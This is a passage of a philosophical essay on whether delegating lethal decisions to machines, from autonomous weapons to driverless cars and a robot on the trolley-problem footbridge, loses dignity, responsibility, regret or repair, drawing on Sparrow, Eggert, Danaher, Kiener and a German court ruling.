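Perhaps the degree of disrespect depends on how much the commander leaves undecided. An artillery officer who shells a trench has decided to kill the men who are in it at that moment, even though she cannot name them. A commander who sends a drone to search a forest for a week has decided to kill whichever soldiers it finds, knowing almost nothing about what they will be doing at the time. On this view, the disrespect would be slight when a missile chooses between two warships and greater when a swarm hunts for individuals. Physical distance would matter much less, since the pilot of a remotely controlled drone may watch one man for days from another continent and see more of his life than a rifleman could.

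Accepting this view means giving up the idea that autonomous weapons are a unique category. According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, people who want to prohibit them have struggled to agree on a feature that all these weapons share, that nothing else has, and that always violates dignity. If disrespect comes in degrees, such a feature may not exist, which would make it hard to base a complete ban on dignity alone.

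### The hijacked aircraft

A German law of January 2005 shows that a decision made by a person can still violate dignity. Parliament passed it in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. It allowed the defence minister to order the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft that somebody intended to use against human lives. On 15 February 2006 Germany's highest court declared this provision void, partly on the technical ground that the federal government lacked the power to make such a law (Federal Constitutional Court, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void*, press release, 2006).

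The Federal Constitutional Court's other ground, in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, was that the law violated the right to life together with the guarantee of human dignity, insofar as it affected innocent people on board. The state would be treating the passengers as mere objects in an operation to save others. The German constitution makes dignity inviolable, so the number of people on the ground made no difference. DW's *Court Scraps Law on Shooting Down Hijacked Planes* (2006) quotes the court's president, Hans-Jürgen Papier, as saying that the protection of dignity "is strict and an infringement is not permissible".

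A human minister would have given the order. He might have known the passengers' names, agonised over the decision and thought about them for the rest of his life. He would then have borne the moral weight as fully as Susienka could ask, but the order would still have violated their dignity. So having a human make the decision doesn't guarantee respect. By the court's standard, passengers would even be treated better under an automatic defence system that never fired on aircraft with innocent people aboard than under a conscientious minister who ordered such an aircraft shot down.

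The court limited this part of its ruling to innocent people, so its objection does not cover a plane carrying only hijackers. Nagel's principle may explain why, since shooting down the hijackers would be a response to something they chose to do. In both cases the question is what the state does to people and on what grounds. Someone who accepts this could still think that respect also requires a human to make the decision, because the court had no reason to consider that.

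The ruling is also open to dispute. The passengers would probably have died within minutes anyway, and their deaths would not have been the means of stopping the attack. If shooting down the plane treats them as objects, turning the trolley seems morally doubtful too, since the man on the side track would otherwise have lived. But the court was judging a standing power of the state, not what a bystander may do in an emergency.

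### Doubts about dignity

Some philosophers think that arguments rely too heavily on the word "dignity". Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, describes it as an open concept that lets even fierce opponents voice agreement. According to Sharkey, he complains that people use it to cover all of morality or simply to express disgust. He would restrict it to a short list of individuals' basic rights, such as the right not to suffer severe humiliation and the right not to be treated merely as a means.

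Birnbacher denies that being killed by a machine is demeaning in itself. Soldiers know what war involves. Civilians who live under the threat of autonomous weapons may feel dread severe enough to violate their dignity, as torture does, but missiles and remotely controlled drones can cause the same dread. Koch, in *Human Dignity and "Autonomous" Robotics*, goes further and asks whether precise weapons that kill at once might be better than crude ones that leave people to die slowly.

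Sharkey supports a ban on autonomous weapons and thinks they violate dignity, but she advises campaigners not to rely on the dignity argument alone, because people disagree about what dignity is and other weapons violate it too. She is more convinced by the argument that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* gives the opposite advice, because better technology could solve that problem, but the objection that only humans should make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield would remain.

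Sharkey's advice may be good politics, but it doesn't help with the matched pair, where the machine makes no mistakes. An argument from dignity has to succeed by itself there, and Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, points out that merely asserting that these weapons threaten dignity begs the question. Susienka and Skerker et al. explain who has the duty and where it comes from, but their accounts cover patients, defendants and people caught up in war. Neither gives the man on the side track a claim against anyone in particular.

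### What killing by machine expresses

Sparrow accepts that missiles weaken his first argument and bases a second on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime, even though it causes him no suffering, because it expresses contempt for his humanity. Whether an act counts as mutilation depends partly on what a society takes the act to mean. Sparrow thinks that whether killing by machine is disrespectful also depends partly on how people understand it. He cites a survey that found widespread hostility to it, and concludes that sending a robot to kill someone expresses profound disrespect because most people see it that way. He admits that this makes the case against autonomous weapons "much weaker than critics might prefer", but thinks it is still strong enough to justify a ban.

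Conventions can make an act disrespectful. European nobles once expected to be beheaded rather than hanged, so hanging one would have been an extra insult. In an ICRC article, Ariadna Pop considers a modern version of this idea. If dignity means that everyone now has the rank that nobles used to have, then being killed by a machine, a lesser entity, might be an indignity. Pop notes that critics of autonomous weapons do not make this argument.

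If the disrespect depends on convention, however, it can disappear. Many Christians once thought cremation desecrated the body, and now it is ordinary. After thirty years of autonomous weapons, people might see nothing insulting in them. Sparrow's argument would then no longer apply, even though the machines would understand death no better than before. Skerker and colleagues also doubt that public opinion can settle the matter. Surveys of hostility to killer robots are hard to interpret, because some people may oppose them for fear of malfunction and not because they find them disrespectful. Others may object that machines cannot value life, but that is an argument about the act itself, and it supports their opposition only if it is sound.

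Convention still gives people a reason to hesitate before letting a machine decide. A hospital that knows its patients' families would feel insulted by a machine's decision should take that into account, even if it thinks they are mistaken. But if the machine saved lives, that would usually matter more than the families' feelings.

### When the victim would prefer the machine

Some people might want the machine to decide. Sparrow discusses a claim by Brian Williams that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. Those drones had human pilots, but someone could make the same argument for autonomous weapons. Sparrow considers such consent coerced, because the civilians are probably not responsible for the conflict and the attacker is in effect telling them to accept the machines or face frightened, poorly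 trained soldiers. He says it may be rational for them to prefer the machines, but this "hardly justifies their use".

Sparrow is right that the preference cannot justify attacking them, but it may still matter to how the attack is carried out. A condemned prisoner's choice between two methods of execution does not make the execution just, but overriding his choice on the ground that the other method is more dignified would be a further insult. Similarly, if a village is going to be attacked anyway, it would be strange to send soldiers out of respect for villagers who would rather face machines.

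Susienka accepts that people who have experienced biased treatment may prefer an AI judge, and she does not want to prevent them from having one. She takes their preference as a sign that something has gone wrong between people, and she would rather repair that. This is sensible, but a defendant whose trial is next week cannot wait for the repair. If he asks for an AI judge because he expects a human one to despise him, it is hard to argue that granting his request denies him respect. Any remaining objection would have to rest on something else, perhaps the harm to judges and the public.

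## Responsibility and regret after a death

Whether a decision shows respect depends on how someone makes it, but a human decider is also someone the bereaved can face afterwards. Suppose the daughter of the man on the side track comes to the junction a week later and finds the woman who turned the trolley. The daughter may want to blame her, learn why her father died, or have someone make amends as far as anyone can. She may also want to see that his death troubles the person who caused it. If an automated controller moved the rails, she finds only its locked cabinet, and nobody there who made the decision.

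The daughter could get some of these things without the others. The woman did the right thing, so blaming her would be unfair, but she can still explain what she saw. The railway may owe the daughter money even if the woman doesn't. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) reports that a European Commission expert group on driverless cars named three gaps that can open after a machine causes harm. In a culpability gap there is no one to blame, in an accountability gap no one to give a public account, and in a compensation gap no one to pay. The group did not name a gap for cases where no one feels what happened.

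Most of the debate is about blame, which matters least when a person and a machine would both make the right decision. Nobody is to blame in either case, so delegating the decision does not let anyone escape blame. An argument based on responsibility must therefore concern machines' mistakes or something other than blame.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that machines that learn would do things for which nobody could justly be held responsible. The operator of an ordinary machine knows from the manual what to expect, so she controls the machine and is responsible for what it does. If the machine does something the manual doesn't describe, the manufacturer is responsible. One of Matthias's examples of a machine that learns is a program that looks for lung cancer in tissue samples, meant for rural areas without an experienced pathologist. Its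 programmer has made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this causes more false alarms. When it diagnoses cancer in a healthy patient, the programmer can say that he chose the less dangerous kind of error. No expert checked the result, because the program was used for lack of an expert.

In outline, the argument is:

1. We can justly hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
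2. Nobody has that much control over some of what a learning machine does.
3. So for some of what it does, we cannot justly hold anyone responsible.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to abandon such machines, but he believed that morality and law would have to deal with the gap. Many of today's systems stop learning before anyone uses them, so developers can at least test the finished version and estimate how often it will go wrong. Matthias did not think such estimates helped, because a low error rate does not guarantee that a system will be right in a particular case.

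Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned the gap into an argument against autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. It has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for anyone else. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a human pilot had done this, we would try him for a war crime. Sparrow's argument about the machine runs:

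1. A side fights justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for this attack, because they built a system to make choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander cannot fairly answer for it either, because her orders did not determine which targets the weapon chose.
4. The machine cannot answer for it, because we cannot punish something that cannot suffer.
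5. So it is unjust to use such weapons.

A machine that could suffer might avoid the fourth premise. Sparrow replies that if its suffering moved us as a person's does, we would have to mourn its destruction as we mourn a soldier's, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone. He accepts that accidents happen in any war and that sometimes nobody can answer for them, but he objects to a weapon that typically leaves nobody to answer for the deaths it causes.

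The first premise covers lawful killings as well as crimes, so it is relevant to the matched pair. Sparrow thinks that we treat enemies like vermin unless somebody accepts responsibility for killing them. He adds that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and the reasons for the killing. Relatives could be owed that explanation even if nobody had done anything wrong.

### Fault and acceptable risk

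Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too young to answer for what they do. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think the comparison counts against him. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted children in and around northern Uganda and armed them, and nobody doubts he is responsible for the killings they carried out. Giving a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it is at least negligent. If a government sends out a robot that can't reliably tell a surrendering soldier from a fighting one, the people who sent it are at fault, from the commander up to the politicians.

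Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, makes a similar point with the case of Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who murdered a fourteen-year-old girl and her family. Before the murders, Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and had written on a form that this was his only interest. Schieman argues that Green's superiors share the blame because they kept him in the field, and that this does not reduce Green's own blame. Schieman expects commanders to bear a heavier burden with autonomous weapons, since they will need to understand machines whose behaviour is hard to predict.

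Both examples are convincing, but in both the people in charge had plenty of warning. They don't show who, if anyone, is responsible when a weapon that engineers built carefully, and that passed every reasonable test, kills someone it shouldn't have. If a human soldier had done the killing, he might be guilty even if his commander was not. When a machine replaces the soldier, his share of the guilt does not automatically pass to the commander.

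Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be to blame in such a case, and they think this is common with engineered things. If a bridge marked for five tons collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is at fault, and if it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is at fault. But if it falls in a once-in-300-years flood, and making it strong enough to survive would have wasted money needed elsewhere, nobody is at fault for the deaths. A system's tolerance level, in Simpson and Müller's terms, is how reliable it ought to be. For some products, one failure can't show whether the product meets that level. If a malaria drug may cause hallucinations in up to one patient in a thousand, we have to know how many patients had them before we can say that anything went wrong. The company might still owe the patient compensation, even though it was right to sell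 the drug.

Simpson and Müller conclude that the important question about autonomous weapons is how much risk an army may impose on people who have not agreed to it. They hold that robots are permissible only if an enemy force that includes them exposes a country's civilians to less risk of unjust death than an entirely human force would, and only if the risk from the force with robots is as low as the technology allows. If robots meet this test, an occasional wrongful death need not be anyone's fault.

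The test depends on how risk is distributed as well as on how many lives are saved. Suppose 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so we should expect 40 deaths. One policy cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for most of them but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million. We should then expect only 11 deaths, but a million people face five times the danger for the sake of everybody else. Another policy removes the risk entirely for ten million people and halves it for the other ten million. We should then expect 10 deaths, and everyone benefits, though not equally. Simpson and Müller think that robots could be like the second policy, because the soldiers who stay at home would face no risk and the enemy's civilians would face less than before.

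This is a better standard than requiring a culprit for every death, but it is demanding. A weapon could lower the average risk to civilians but raise it for farmers if it tended to mistake long tools for rifles. For them, it would be like the first policy. The comparison also assumes that the same battles would happen either way. A government that risks none of its own soldiers may go to war more readily, so the civilians' real alternative to r₂ might be peace.

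Sparrow's point about relatives would still hold even if a weapon passed the test, because the fact that r₂ was lower than r₁ would not give a mother the explanation she wants when she asks why the weapon killed her son.

### Volunteering to answer

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could give a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous robots do. Owners of driverless cars might make a similar commitment when they buy one. Linda Eggert suggests that owners might have reason to accept this responsibility because they expect to benefit from the cars. But she notes that the principle that beneficiaries should pay usually applies to people who have gained from an injustice, whereas the expected benefit here includes fewer deaths.

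If a general volunteers to take responsibility, that removes part of Sparrow's difficulty, because it is less unfair to hold her to a promise she made freely. She can pay compensation or resign if that is what people want, but signing a document cannot make her guilty, just as paying for a window his son broke does not make a father a vandal. Punishing her as though she had ordered the bombing of the surrendering soldiers would mean punishing an innocent woman, even though she had agreed to it.

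The general's explanation would also be limited. *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (*Ethics & International Affairs*, 2026) traces "responsibility" to a Latin word for pledging something in return, and argues that it means answering to other people as human beings. The general can meet a dead man's family, listen to them, and tell them why the army used the weapon and what its records show. But if they ask why she thought this man had to die, she has to admit that she had never thought about him.

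### Repair and the number of deaths

Compensation is the easiest thing to preserve when life-and-death decisions are delegated to AI. Eggert points out that a duty to compensate need not depend on moral responsibility. Someone may owe compensation because she caused the harm, belongs to the community that caused it, or benefited from it. Heirs and governments sometimes compensate people for wrongs whose perpetrators are dead. So manufacturers could pay into a fund that supports the families of people killed by driverless cars, even if nobody was at fault.

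Eggert nevertheless thinks that something is lost if this becomes the usual arrangement. She thinks repairing a wrong has value beyond the good that the money does, and that a world is in better moral order when the duty to repair falls on people because of what they did. A thief who returns a watch does something that an insurance company cannot do by sending a cheque for the same amount. Eggert therefore sees a pro tanto reason not to delegate harmful acts when delegation would make this kind of repair impossible. She answers the worry that this revives the sale of indulgences, with a right to harm people available to anyone who can pay afterwards, by saying that the possibility of repair makes the world after the harm less bad but does not make the harm any more permissible.

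Having someone who can answer for a death can conflict with saving lives. Imagine two countries of the same size. In the first, people drive, and a thousand pedestrians die each year. For every death there is a driver who can explain what happened, apologise and, if she was at fault, accept punishment. In the second, machines drive, and nobody can answer for any of the deaths. If a thousand pedestrians also die each year in the second country, the first may seem slightly better. If only five hundred die in the second, hardly anyone would prefer the human drivers.

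We can work out how much it would have to matter that someone answers for a death in the intermediate cases. Suppose that having someone answer for a death removes a fraction v of its badness. If N people die in the country with human drivers and M in the country with machines, the human drivers are preferable only when N(1 − v) < M, or v > 1 − M/N. With 1,000 deaths against 900, having someone answer for a death would have to remove more than a tenth of its badness. A pedestrian can ask whether she would accept an 11 percent higher risk of being killed so that her family would have a driver to question if she died. Most people would presumably refuse, though they might hesitate if the numbers were 1,000 and 999.

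Even this comparison favours human drivers too much. Some of them were drunk or looking at their phones, which is why they have something to put right. They wronged the people they killed, and it would be odd to count that wrong in human drivers' favour because it creates an opportunity for repair. Eggert similarly objects to accepting more deaths for the sake of accountability. She argues that repairing violations of people's rights matters because the rights matter, so preventing the violations should come first. She doesn't say how much weight repair should have when the difference in deaths is small, and thinks it may vary from case to case.

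Eggert notes that driverless cars will save some people whom a drunk driver would have hit and kill others who would have come home safely. A widow whose husband is in the second group gains nothing from hearing that fewer people die overall. This is a good reason to make sure that somebody owes her an explanation and support, but not to return to human driving, which would kill more people and leave more widows with the same complaint.

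### The lorry driver

Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Everyone who saw the accident regrets it, but the driver's regret is different because he was the one who did it. Williams called this agent-regret. Kiener describes it in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) as sorrow together with the driver's wish that his own actions had not contributed to the death. We would try to persuade him that he wasn't to blame, but we would be appalled if he shrugged and said that it was bad luck and had nothing to do with him.

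One explanation is that he owes the family something even though he did nothing wrong. Kiener builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason still applies after someone justifiably fails to act on it. A father who has promised his children a trip to the beach may have to deal with an emergency instead. He is right to do so, but he should take them tomorrow or, if he can't, make it up to them in another way. Similarly, someone who justifiably breaks a promise to a friend still owes an apology.

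Kiener extends this to accidents, arguing that someone who causes a harm is answerable for it if she had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if she took every precaution. On his view, the lorry driver owes the child's parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he had been careful, though a short answer may be enough. The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees, because hitting the child shows nothing about the driver's judgement, and Kiener admits that his argument isn't conclusive. But the argument does explain why the driver who shrugs seems to insult the parents, which is hard to explain if he owes them nothing.

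The woman at the switch has a stronger reason than the lorry driver to feel that she owes something, because she knew that the man would die and turned the trolley anyway. In Thomson's terms, if turning the trolley was permissible, she infringed the man's right not to be killed but did not violate it. His right still counted, and his daughter can reasonably expect her to acknowledge that. Williams thought that moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire more than conflicts of belief. Someone who learns that her wedding was on a Saturday stops believing that it was on a Friday, but someone who spends the summer in Aruba may still wish that she had also gone to New York. Similarly, the woman can be sure that she chose correctly and still feel the force of the claim that she could not honour.

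People can still owe the family an answer when an AI controller switches the track. Kiener thinks there is too much responsibility for AI rather than too little. If a driverless lorry kills someone, engineers, testers, regulators, interface designers and users may all have contributed, and many of them had a duty to guard against such accidents. But when a dozen people each owe the family part of that answer, each can wait for the others to speak. A railway could avoid this by giving one person the job of meeting the family, showing them the records and apologising on its behalf.

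Regret is harder to assign than responsibility. The installer might feel some regret on reading about the accident, but an engineer whose software is in a million cars could not feel about every death as the lorry driver feels about one. He might stop noticing them, and it is hard to say he shouldn't, since he might be unable to work otherwise. So delegation probably leaves some deaths that nobody experiences as something they did.

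It is less clear that the absence of agent-regret wrongs anybody. When a tree falls on a child in a storm, no one feels agent-regret, and the parents are not denied anything they were owed. A machine differs from a tree because people chose to put it there and benefit from it, so they owe the parents an explanation. But if they gave an honest one and helped the family, the parents' remaining complaint, that nobody feels agent-regret over the death, would be weak. The parents might even be relieved not to have to think about a driver's suffering as well as their own. The loss is mainly that of a fitting response by the person who acted, which makes it agent-centred.

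### Sparing people tragic choices

Danaher thinks that we should sometimes welcome the absence of a responsible person. He is concerned with tragic choices, in which moral claims conflict and any decision leaves one of them unmet, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients. He says that people respond by persuading themselves that there was no real conflict, passing the decision to someone else, or deciding and living with the consequences. The last response, though it sounds admirable, can mean years of guilt and unfair blame from people who would have chosen differently. Passing the decision to another person only moves the burden. A machine can make the decision without suffering for it, so he sees delegation to machines as a less painful way out, provided that we don't insist on tracing responsibility back to a human.

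He limits the proposal to truly tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to trust. He also accepts that people who always delegated would lose the ability to make moral decisions. Within those limits, the proposal has obvious appeal, and at least one participant in the kidney interviews would probably have welcomed it.

Psychologists use the term moral injury for the lasting distress of people who have done, or failed to prevent, something that violates their own moral standards. Some soldiers and doctors plainly suffer from it, but Danaher offers little evidence that delegating decisions to AI would help them. His example of a burden that falls on other people is Facebook's content moderators, who review disturbing posts so that the rest of us don't have to see them. They seem a poor match for doctors, because much of their distress presumably comes from what they see and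 not from having to choose. If a nurse's distress came mostly from seeing a patient die, software that chose which patient to treat would help her little, since she would still be at the other patient's bedside. It would help her more if her distress came from having made the choice.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci denies that delegation removes responsibility. If hospital managers divided money between treatments themselves, they would be responsible for the result, and he sees no reason why letting a machine decide should change that. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the outcome is terrible. He compares it to two farmers asking an arbitrator to divide a field so that they no longer have to settle the question themselves. He also argues that nobody should be blamed for the outcome of a tragic choice, so there is no blame for the machine to remove.

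Danaher's warning about blame is right and useful, since people looking for a culprit may blame whoever was nearest to the system, even if she barely controlled it. But the arbitrator is an awkward example for him. A farmer who thinks the division was unfair can ask the arbitrator for her reasons, and she can give them. The example therefore supports handing a hard choice to someone who can answer for it, but not leaving people with nobody to ask.

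Danaher's argument about transparency has the same problem. Programming a trade-off can force people to state openly whose interests they are sacrificing, which may make the burden heavier. He suggests that it may therefore sometimes be better to use an opaque system, so that nobody has to face exactly how it weighed one claim against another. This might spare the managers, but the patients it decided against could not find out why. It would also help anyone who wanted to pass off a selfish policy as a tragic necessity. Danaher sees this danger and wants open discussion beforehand of whether a choice is really tragic, but people would struggle to discuss that properly when the system was chosen because it is opaque.

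Danaher's view is also in tension with its starting point. If tragic choices leave a claim unmet, the claim remains unmet when a machine chooses, and the only change is that nobody has to notice it. Danaher criticises people for hiding from the truth when they persuade themselves that there was no conflict. A hospital that handed its hardest choices to a machine and told its staff to stop thinking about them would be doing something similar. Danaher concedes part of this when he says that choosing between these ways of coping is itself a kind of tragic choice.

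A hospital could keep much of the benefit he describes without going so far. It could let a system choose which patient gets the last bed, blame nobody for a choice made properly, and still send a doctor to explain the decision to the other patient's family. The conversation would be painful for her, but she would not have the memory of making the choice. The family might ask whether she would have chosen the same way, and to answer honestly she would need to have thought carefully about the case.

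## Whether a machine may do what a person may not

A matched pair is based on the assumption that if turning the trolley is right for the woman at the switch, it is right for the controller too. This assumption seems safe at the junction but less so on the footbridge. Suppose a railway puts a robot on the footbridge, and when a trolley heads for five people, the robot throws a large man into its path. Linda Eggert asks whether this is wrong, as most people think it would be for a human bystander.

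### The robot on the footbridge

Her problem runs roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong for a person to push the man off the bridge, even to save five people.
2. What makes it wrong is agent-centred, above all that the person sets out to use the man as a means of stopping the trolley.
3. An act has agent-centred features only if a moral agent performs it.
4. The robot is not a moral agent.
5. So when the robot pushes the man, whatever made the push wrong is missing.
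6. So the push may be permissible for the robot, although it would be wrong for a person.

Eggert calls this perverting permissibility, because people could apparently make a forbidden act acceptable by building a machine to do it. To support the second step, she compares being hit on the head by a person with being hit by a falling branch that somebody could have caught. The injury may be the same, but she thinks the person's blow is worse, partly because of what it shows about that person.

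Eggert is confident only that some of the wrong is agent-centred. The argument works only if all of it is, or at least enough that the rest would not by itself make the push wrong. If the man has a right not to be used as a brake, the push may be wrong whoever or whatever does it.

Eggert then asks whether anyone may put the robot on the bridge. She finds it odd to forbid this if the robot may push the man, but just as odd to let people arrange for a robot to push him if they may not push him themselves. She leaves the question open.

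Some of the difficulty comes from the word "permissible". A boulder that rolls onto a hiker breaches no duty, because boulders have none, but that doesn't mean somebody may set it rolling. If the robot isn't a moral agent, its push breaches no duty either. But a person puts the robot on the bridge, and that person has duties to the man. So one can accept the first five steps and still forbid the railway to install the robot.

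Eggert's problem complicates the idea of a moral loss. If delegation removes whatever depends on the person who acts, it removes bad things along with good ones. Replacing the racist soldier with a machine removes his hatred, which made us think worse of him but did not obviously make his lawful shots wrong. In the footbridge case, removing the human agent might remove what made the killing wrong. The robot's push would then be better than an otherwise identical push by a person. To work out what is lost through delegation, we therefore have to subtract the wrongs a person would have committed from the value they would have contributed.

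It is hard to believe that the machine's version really is better here. The man going over the railing would hardly be relieved to learn that nothing on the bridge had intended to use him, and his family would object just as much. Most of what is wrong with the push seems to concern him and not the pusher. Ordinary opinion also gives the robot no special licence, since people asked how each should decide apply the same norms to artificial and human agents, according to Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*

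### Constraints on people and on robots

A moral constraint forbids an act even when the act would do more good than any alternative. *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing*, a chapter by Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves, argues that constraints may not bind robots. According to the summary in The Philosophers' Magazine's *Robot Ethics 2.0*, robots are not really moral agents, so an ethics for robots should be consequentialist and judge what they do only by the results. It does not follow that people, who are moral agents, may create robots that ignore constraints.

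Someone who may not push the man off the bridge can still think that, counting lives, it would be better if the wind blew him off. In the same way, it could be better for the robot to push him and still be wrong to build a robot that will.

How wrong it is to build a robot that would push someone might depend on how likely it is ever to do so. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, discuss a suggestion by Talbot and his colleagues that the constraint against harming does not weaken in proportion to the probability of harm, while the reason to provide a benefit does. It would be wrong to kill one person to cure any number of headaches, but it might be acceptable to impose a 0.01 percent chance of death on someone for a 0.01 percent chance of curing a billion headaches. If so, it might also be acceptable to program a machine to kill the one person, provided there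 was only a 0.01 percent chance that the situation would arise. Talbot and his colleagues think that driverless cars will very rarely have to choose between respecting rights and doing the most good, so the cars' programmers may often be justified in ignoring constraints.

Francis and Karhu find it surprising that reasons against harming should work so differently from reasons to benefit. They also point out that a company may sell 100,000 cars. If each has a 0.01 percent chance of getting into such a situation, the company should expect about ten such crashes, and the chance of none is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0045 percent. The engineer who writes the rule for the whole fleet therefore cannot treat the killing as a remote possibility, as a buyer can.

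### Whether a robot can use somebody

The claim that a robot has no intentions is also open to dispute. In 1981 the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued that machines cannot act at all, because actions require intentions. *Machine Intentions* discusses her argument and finds that both sides of the debate go too far. Sullins (2006) argues in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* that a robot can be a moral agent without being a person. One of his conditions is that we can explain the robot's behaviour only by attributing to it some "intention" to do good or harm.

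We may be able to decide whether the robot uses the man without settling what intentions are. Suppose he had been too light to stop the trolley. If the robot would then have left him alone, it pushed him because his body would stop the trolley. The controller at the junction is different, since it would have turned the trolley even if the side track had been empty. This test is crude, but it distinguishes the two cases without assuming that either machine has a mind.

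One can also judge a machine's action by its instructions. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) regard actions as based on reasons with an if-then form, which also suits instructions for machines. They derive ethical principles from what such reasons need to be coherent. On such an approach, one could object to the instruction "if a heavy person is within reach and his body would stop the trolley, push him" without asking what the robot intended.

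Eggert doubted that engineers could code the difference between killing as a means and killing as a side effect, or that a machine could learn it from examples. People can at least write the difference down for a machine. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution for a "deontological agent", which accepts moral constraints. One article of the constitution states the doctrine of double effect, which Foot discussed in 1967. A model given this rule may still fail to recognise a footbridge case in an unfamiliar form.

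Another article in this constitution forbids an agent to violate a constraint even to prevent worse violations by others, and refers to keeping one's own moral agency "untainted". That is a strange aim to give a machine. If the robot has no moral agency, five people would die to protect something it doesn't have. A better reason for the robot to leave the man alone would have to be about the man himself.

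### Kamm's ambulance

Frances Kamm imagined a self-driving vehicle in 1996. According to *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023), it was an ambulance that someone had to program in advance either always to get dying patients to hospital as fast as possible, even if that meant hitting pedestrians, or never to do so. Francis and Karhu mention a later variation in which a community fits its ambulances with an automatic braking system that prevents them from stopping for an innocent pedestrian whenever stopping would lead to more deaths on board. Everyone might be safer with the system, since anyone may need an ambulance one day, but installing it seems wrong. The driver has no choice about hitting the pedestrian, so the wrong must lie with the community or in what happens to the pedestrian.

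Kamm has since joined the debate about real driverless cars, and thinks they differ importantly from trolley cases because the people involved may not be equally innocent. Nobody in the trolley cases is at fault for being in danger, but on the road one person may have caused the danger by driving recklessly, which can make him more liable to be harmed than somebody who took every precaution. She adds that trolley cases were designed to explore why some people, using some methods, may kill a smaller number to save a larger one when others may not, and that many car dilemmas don't address this question. Lawlor (2022) gives one that does, asking how someone could think that automated vehicles should not swerve but accept that we should divert the trolley.

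Liability is a fact about the person at risk, so it still counts when a machine makes the decision. But a car would have only the last second before a crash to work out who was at fault. Nyholm also reports the philosopher John Harris's objection that we should not let machines "punish" people by condemning them to death. Letting a danger fall on the person who created it isn't quite punishment, but if the software wrongly identified a cyclist as the cause of the danger, she would die because of a judgment she had no chance to contest.

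### A driver's permissions and a soldier's excuses

A person may also do some things that a machine perhaps may not. Suppose a lorry with failed brakes is rolling towards five people at a crossing. A driver nearby could stop it by swinging his car into its path, but this would almost certainly kill him. Doing it would be heroic, and most of us think he may refuse. Now suppose he is a passenger in a driverless car instead. Eggert points out that a state must treat its citizens' lives as equally valuable, so it might require cars to minimise harm impartially. The car would then have to block the lorry, even though he could have refused to do so if he were driving.

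It isn't clear that the lack of a permission explains the difference. A human chauffeur may give up her own life to stop the lorry, but she may not give up her passenger's, however impartial she is. A car that swung into the lorry's path would be using its passenger to stop the lorry, much as the robot uses the man on the bridge. The driver may sacrifice himself because the life is his own. The car and the chauffeur are both deciding about somebody else's life, and the same constraint seems to protect the passenger from both.

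The passenger's position is weaker when his own car is the danger. If its brakes fail with five people on the crossing, and the only other way is into a wall, a human driver who carries on to save himself kills five people. His right to do that is much more doubtful than his right not to rescue them. A car that turned into the wall would move an existing threat from five people to one, as the controller does at the junction. Nyholm cites research in which people wanted their own cars always to save the person inside and other people's cars to minimise overall harm. Both wishes are understandable, but no single rule for everybody's cars could satisfy both. German law already forbids putting a car's occupants first.

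Eggert's second example is about excuses. Soldiers often kill under duress, or when they cannot find out who has a right not to be harmed, and this can partly excuse them for killing innocent people. A machine has no such excuse, because nobody could blame it in the first place. Eggert infers that the principles for autonomous weapons must be considerably more restrictive than those for soldiers.

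This inference seems too quick, because excusing someone doesn't make the act permissible, as with the drivers whom German courts excuse. A terrified conscript who shoots a farmer has broken the same rule we would want a machine to follow. Still, Eggert may be right about the rules armies actually write. If a rule lets soldiers fire early because they are protecting their own lives, there is no reason to extend it to a machine, which has no life to protect.

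Eggert also thinks that the principles for machines vary by setting, because cars should minimise overall harm whereas weapons should attack only people who are liable to attack. She says that the same principles apply to people in every setting. But human bus drivers and soldiers have different tasks too. A principle such as "do not attack people who are not liable, and keep other harm as low as you can" would cover them both, and it seems to cover their machines just as well.

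### The rights of the man on the bridge

One way to avoid perverting permissibility is to base the constraint on the victim's rights. Eggert suggests this herself, giving the example of a weapon with the rule "never kill civilians". *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* (2019) draws on Kant's philosophy and proposes holding machines to duties of justice but not to duties of virtue. An act is just in this sense if it is compatible with everyone else's freedom under a universal law. A machine could fail that standard by throwing a man off a bridge, even if it had no motives at all.

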